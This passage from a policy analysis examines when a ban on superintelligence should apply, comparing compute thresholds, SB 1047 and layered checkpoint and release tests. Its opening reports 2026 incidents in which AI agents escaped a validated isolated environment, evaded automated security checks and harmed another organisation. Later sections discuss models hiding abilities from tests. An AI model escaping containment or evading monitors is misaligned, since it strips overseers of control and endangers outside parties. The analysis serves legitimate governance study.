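The 2026 incidents support some of METR's concerns more than others. Models have repeatedly acted against their developers' wishes, and some of the harm fell on other organisations. No employee appears as a culprit in these accounts, though someone who misused a secret model would have little reason to report it. For theft, the nearest precedent is the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, described earlier. The July break-in is indirect evidence of the same risk, since a skilled human intruder might have reached the same secrets inside OpenAI that its agents did.

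Secret gains in power are still mostly a projection. A private lead in mathematics gives a company a commercial and scientific advantage, but not control over a country. Self-sustaining acceleration is also a projection. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but the data are poor.

In every incident described above, people eventually regained control. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems.

 

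The agents also made it easier by hiding badly. METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding people, according to The Next Web. A superintelligence could presumably hide too well for people to find it, and then the remedy that worked in July would fail. This is an inference from weaker systems, and its strength depends partly on whether defences improve as quickly as models do.

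Defenders might also use AI. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to detect and contain the attack, and OpenAI has since given it access to OpenAI models for defence. But while the best model stays unreleased, nobody but its developer has a tool of equal strength. This makes a long delay before release more dangerous. It is also a reason to give selected defenders early access, which a strict ban on release would forbid.

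### What would settle the question

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to publish evidence on what their internal incidents reveal, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Evidence on theft and on the length of the interval before release would also change a reasonable person's view of when a ban should take effect.

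| Question | The interval looks harmless if | The interval looks decisive if |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead are private models? | The gap stays at a few weeks, including models that nobody plans to release | A company keeps a model far ahead of public ones for a year |
| Could internal agents do serious harm unnoticed? | Outside testers with full access can't get such an attack past the monitors | They can, or a real incident stays hidden for months |
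| Do incident reports show the real problem? | Incidents become rarer, and outsiders find no hidden misbehaviour | Training has only taught models to conceal it |
| Could someone steal the weights? | Expert attackers hired to try it fail | They succeed |
| Is research feeding on itself? | The productivity gain per index point stays well below the threshold as models improve | Progress accelerates with the same staff and chips |

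Companies could answer most of these questions without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the compute used to train recent models, the division of research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. METR ran risk assessment exercises in February and March 2026 and again from August to October. It accepts no payment for this work, but it depends on companies to give it access, and a company with something to hide can decline.

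The evidence for harmlessness would also go out of date. A finding that monitors catch today's agents is weak evidence that they would catch a model much better at deception. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment that its agents escaped from in July. Outsiders would therefore have to repeat the tests for each new generation of models, preferably before staff start to use it.

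## The costs of acting too early or too late, and combined triggers

A ban on superintelligence can err by stopping a model that would have been safe and useful, or by applying too late, after a forbidden model already exists and may have done harm. An earlier trigger makes the first error more common and the second rarer. The harm from acting too late depends on how much damage an unreleased model can do. The loss from acting too early depends on how many harmless models the rule stops, what they would have been worth, and whether somebody else builds them anyway.

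Political pressure can lead governments to act too early or too late. They may act too early because everyone would notice a catastrophe, while nobody can identify a drug that a cancelled model would have helped to find. They may act too late because a company that loses an expensive training run will hire lobbyists, while the people a superintelligence might hurt don't know who they are.

### The innovation objection

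Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a blunt case against acting early on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. He called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He expects more capable systems to speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He argues that these benefits are "already tangible", while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development, and he warns that China won't stop just because the United States does.

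The argument about tangible benefits is stronger against the bill's pause than against its ban on superintelligence. The pause would stop new training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, which could delay the next versions of products people already use. But the benefits people can see today come from systems that are not superintelligent. The medical benefits of superintelligence are still predictions, as is the danger it might pose to governments. The sponsors can cite recent cases of agents escaping their developers' control as evidence of danger, though those incidents were far less serious than the overthrow of a government.

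Castro's point about China is harder to answer. Leahy and Alfour accept it for chips, data centres and current models, but not for superintelligence, because they think nobody could control it. If they are right, a country that refuses to build one gives up nothing of value, although a rival's could still harm it. If a government could control a superintelligence, a country that gave it up alone might remain militarily inferior permanently. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, but its pause would start without them.

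Governments have endorsed a milder version of the objection. The trade site Forkast reported that, at the start of September 2026, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new regulators specifically for AI and favour each sector's existing rules. That advice implies a late trigger, because medical and aviation regulators can judge an AI product when someone wants to use it in a hospital or an aircraft, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a training run.

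### The reply from irreversibility

Supporters of early rules can answer that acting too late is harder to reverse than acting too early. A developer that stops a training run keeps its data, chips and staff, and can restart if the fear proves unfounded. Nobody knows how to recall a superintelligence that has escaped. Leahy and Alfour come close to this argument when they write that the only known way to avoid the risk of extinction is not to build such a system anywhere.

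In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one option can't be undone and better information is coming, it's worth giving up some expected benefit to keep the other options open. On this view, stopping a safe model only delays its benefits.

The reply has limits. Delay can be irreversible for a patient who dies waiting for a treatment, and a lead that China gains during an American pause might last. Waiting is also valuable only if people learn something in the meantime, so a halt that also stopped safety research would undermine its own justification. Finally, the argument gives more support to a ban that ends when the evidence changes than to a permanent one. The Statement on Superintelligence, which sets conditions for lifting its prohibition, fits the argument more closely than the Sanders–Casar bill does.

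### How many models a threshold would catch

No model released by mid-2025 was superintelligent, so every model that a compute threshold covered by then was a false alarm for the purposes of a ban. The number of these models shows how much AI development an early rule could needlessly restrict.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and couldn't rule out 22 more. Only two had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch AI labelled the Claude estimate speculative. The list ends in mid-2025. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still used it in October 2026, so nobody seems to have published a newer full count.

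The number of AI models above compute thresholds has grown. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates the number of such models to the end of 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts it to 2030.

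| Threshold | Laws and proposals that use it | Models above it in mid-2025 | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Cap in the MIRI agreement | 50 to 100 | None given |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act; Sanders–Casar pause | 33, perhaps up to 55 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (median 165) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | S. 2938; California and New York laws | 2, one of them uncertain | About 30 by the start of 2027; 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 (median 81); 235 by 2030 |

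The forecasts are rough. Epoch AI forecasts 10 to 80 models for the start of 2027, depending on how much companies invest, and 61 to 528 for 2030. It counts a base model and everything post-trained from it as one model, and it leaves out undisclosed models, which a ban with an early trigger would also have to deal with.

Outsiders also often have to guess how much compute a model used. When Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU's law nor Biden's former order included an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

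Raising the threshold would exempt more harmless models, but size is a poor guide to which models to stop. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

### A simple comparison of the two errors

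A formula helps to show what the disagreement turns on. It is an original illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published work.

Suppose a law covers a class of models, such as every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Let *p* be the chance that a model in the class is dangerous, *H* the total harm a dangerous model would do if nobody stopped it, and *q* the share of that harm that occurs before release. Let *B* be the benefit lost by stopping a safe model.

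A training rule that stops the whole class prevents all the harm but loses the benefit of the safe models. Its expected cost per model is (1 − *p*)*B*. A release rule with a perfect test loses none of the benefit, but it acts after a share *q* of the harm has already happened, so its expected cost is *pqH*. The training rule is therefore better when

*pqH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Suppose that one model in a hundred is dangerous and that its harm would be a thousand times the benefit of a safe model, so *p* = 0.01 and *H* = 1,000*B*. The left side is then 10*qB* and the right side is 0.99*B*. The training rule is better if *q* exceeds 9.9%, about a tenth of the harm.

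The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each cell below gives the share of harm that must occur before release for the training rule to be the better choice.

| Chance that a model is dangerous | Harm = 100*B* | Harm = 1,000*B* | Harm = 10,000*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release rule always wins | 99.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

The model counts make *p* more concrete. Suppose exactly one model above a threshold will be dangerous. Under the median forecasts for the end of 2028, *p* is then 1 in 81 for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and 1 in 165 for 10²⁵. If the harm is 1,000*B*, *q* must exceed 8% for the higher threshold and about 16% for the lower one. The lower threshold covers 84 more safe models and no more dangerous ones, so justifying it requires about twice as much early harm.

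People who mainly fear misuse by customers should think *q* is small, because customers can't misuse a model they can't reach, while people who fear theft, or a model escaping during training, should think it is large. For an uncontrollable superintelligence, *q* could be close to 100%, since it might act before anyone releases it. Castro's remark that the risks are speculative is mostly a claim about *p*.

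### What the comparison leaves out

The formula assumes that the test at release always works. Suppose it misses a tenth of dangerous models. With *p* = 0.01 and *H* = 1,000*B*, those misses cause an expected loss of 1*B* per model, slightly more than the 0.99*B* lost under the training rule. The training rule would then be better even if no harm occurred before release. Disagreement about the reliability of tests can therefore matter as much as disagreement about theft or escape.

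The formula also assumes that if the law stops one developer from building a model, nobody else builds an equally dangerous one. If rivals would do so half the time, the training rule prevents only half of the early harm, and *q* has to exceed about 20% instead of 10%. If rivals would always do so, the rule prevents nothing, which is Castro's claim about China. An international agreement would let the law prevent more of this harm.

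Treating *B* as lost for good overstates the loss from a temporary halt. If a delay reduces the benefit by only a tenth, the required *q* falls to about 1%.

A very large *H* decides the result by itself. If someone counts human extinction as a billion times worse than losing one safe model, the formula justifies stopping any class of models that has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous and would do 1% of its harm before release. That could include models much smaller than the ones millions of people use now, which almost nobody proposes banning. People who set *H* that high need another way to draw the line, such as an estimate of how *p* rises with ability. Someone who thinks advanced AI would prevent other catastrophes could inflate *B* in the same way.

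Finally, the formula offers only two choices, a ban before training and a test at release. Testing checkpoints during training gives information that neither of them provides in time. A law can also use several triggers at once.

### SB 1047 and *A Narrow Path*

California came close to enacting a law with several triggers. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause catastrophic harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill forbade both use and release. A company that never sold its model would still have had to meet the requirements for training and internal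 use.

The shutdown requirement shows how an earlier stage can support a later one. An order in June to stop using a model is more useful if the developer was required the previous December to build a way to shut it down.

The law firm ZwillGen says the bill would also have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a training run with $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have been $100 million. SB 53, the successor that became law, caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

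Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost even when companies used them for low-risk purposes, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. The working group he then convened, described in the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, led to that lighter law.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared SB 1047 with its successors. The strictest bills had failed, while modest ones resembling what companies already did had passed. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. This is weaker evidence against combined triggers than it may seem, because companies disliked several other provisions of SB 1047, including duties for firms that rent out computing power. Illinois lawmakers also recently approved mandatory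 outside evaluations, one of the ideas that had been dropped. The comparison ends in June 2026, before the July break-in at Hugging Face.

ControlAI's 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* combines restrictions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban superintelligence itself, AI that improves other AI, and AI that can break out of its environment, and it would require licences. The plan bases its rules mainly on ability, so a model would become illegal as soon as it gained a forbidden ability, even during training. SB 1047, which did not try to ban superintelligence, set a timetable for developers to check their models but no fixed limit on ability. A workable ban needs both a timetable for checks and a fixed limit.

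### A layered rule, stage by stage

A layered law could apply to the example developer as follows.

**Before training.** In December the developer notifies officials that it plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Every run above a fairly low line, perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, requires notice, because giving notice is a small burden. A stronger rule applies to a run that uses more compute than any whose model officials have tested and found well below the forbidden level. The law presumes that such a run could produce a superintelligence, and the developer must rebut this with forecasts and results from smaller runs before it may start. This presumption would be a problem in a criminal trial, but here it decides only whether a company gets permission.

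If officials had cleared Grok 4, the example run would require only notice to them, since it is less than half as large. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so the presumption would still cover most attempts to extend the frontier. Better algorithms would make the comparison with Grok 4 unreliable within a year or two, and officials would then have to lower the threshold.

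**During training.** From January, the developer tests checkpoints on a schedule that officials approve and sends the officials the results. Officials can halt the run when a result comes within the safety margin. The presumption no longer matters much because there is a model to examine.

Staff may only run contained tests on the model until officials permit internal use, which the developer hopes they will do by June. The burden is now on every developer above the notice line, including those that needed no permission to train.

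In September, before release, officials test the finished model. An online service could start with a few customers, but publishing the weights would require a stricter standard and a waiting period.

The consequences of a violation should also depend on what the violation was. A late notice might deserve a fine, but unauthorised internal use of a model near the limit would justify an order to secure its weights and, in serious cases, prosecution.

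### Whether the layers cover each other's gaps

Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk, because a model inside a company may call on other models, rewrite the code they depend on and start new training runs. This is a good reason to use more than one check.

Layering the triggers probably helps most by giving officials information, because they learn from the notice in December which large models to ask about. If the developer never releases the model, the gate at release never applies, but officials can still ask in July why nobody has applied to use it.

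Later layers can also catch models that earlier ones miss. A small model trained on a larger model's answers might use too little compute to require notice. A release gate based on ability would still cover it, provided the law doesn't limit later layers to models that required notice.

SB 1047's stages all depended on the same definition of a covered model, so a developer that stayed under the threshold avoided all of them. This was part of Newsom's complaint, and it is a reason to give each layer its own condition. Even then, a company that trains an efficient model below the notice line, keeps it private and lies about it could evade all four layers. Only inspections or an employee who speaks out would expose the company.

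Test failures are a harder problem because three of the four layers rely on tests. To illustrate their effect, take the same invented numbers, *p* = 0.01 and *H* = 1,000*B*, with 1% of the harm occurring before a checkpoint test and 10% before release. Suppose each test misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones. For simplicity, the layered rule has one checkpoint test and one release test.

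| Rule | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|
| Ban on the whole class before training | 0.99*B* |
| Release test only | 1.95*B* |
| Both tests, which miss different models | 0.38*B* |
| Both tests, which miss the same models | 1.19*B* |

Two tests are much better than a total ban if they fail for unrelated reasons, but worse if a model that hides its ability at the checkpoint also hides it at release. On these numbers, the layered rule is better than the ban as long as the release test catches more than about 22% of the dangerous models that the checkpoint test missed. A law could raise that share by using different testers and methods at each stage, such as examining a model's internal workings at one and having experts attack the safeguards at another. The presumption before training also helps because it doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so a model can't fool it.

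Layering triggers also stops more safe models by mistake. If each test independently stops 5% of safe models, five tests stop about 23% of them. Weekly tests from January to the end of May, about 21 in all, would stop roughly two-thirds. In practice the tests' errors would overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the frequent testing that a small safety margin requires could easily stop more harmless runs than dangerous ones. A bad result on a quick test should therefore pause the run for a fuller examination, and the run should end only if it fails that too.

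Delays at each stage also add up. OpenAI took 25 days to settle its doubts about Astra's hacking ability. If officials took that long at each of the four stages and the developer could do nothing while it waited, the example model's release would slip from September to December. Officials could shorten the delay by examining the model while training or safety work continued, except when the model was close to the limit.

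Officials would need many more staff. Epoch AI's median forecast implies about 200 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP between the start of 2027 and 2030, or more than one a week. With four decisions for each, an agency would make about five decisions a week, and many more if notice started at 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that regulators who underestimate these numbers may lack the capacity to enforce their own rules. An overworked agency would probably start approving applications automatically, which would make the layers ineffective.

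Adding thresholds also gives companies more limits to stay just below. Brookings, writing about SB 53, reports critics' worry that firms will keep training runs slightly below 10²⁶ FLOP. With several thresholds, companies could take advantage of the gaps between them. For instance, if approval to train were hard to get and permission for internal use were easy, a developer might train a modest model, get permission to use it, and then improve it a little at a time. Permission should therefore lapse when the model gains substantial new training or tools.

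Companies might also treat permission to train a model as a promise that they can deploy it. A developer that has spent a billion dollars on an approved run will argue that officials can't fairly forbid the result, and a court may sympathise. The law should state from the start that permission to train gives no right to use the model, so that investors know the risk they are taking. This would discourage some harmless projects, but also runs that their own developers expect to come close to the limit.
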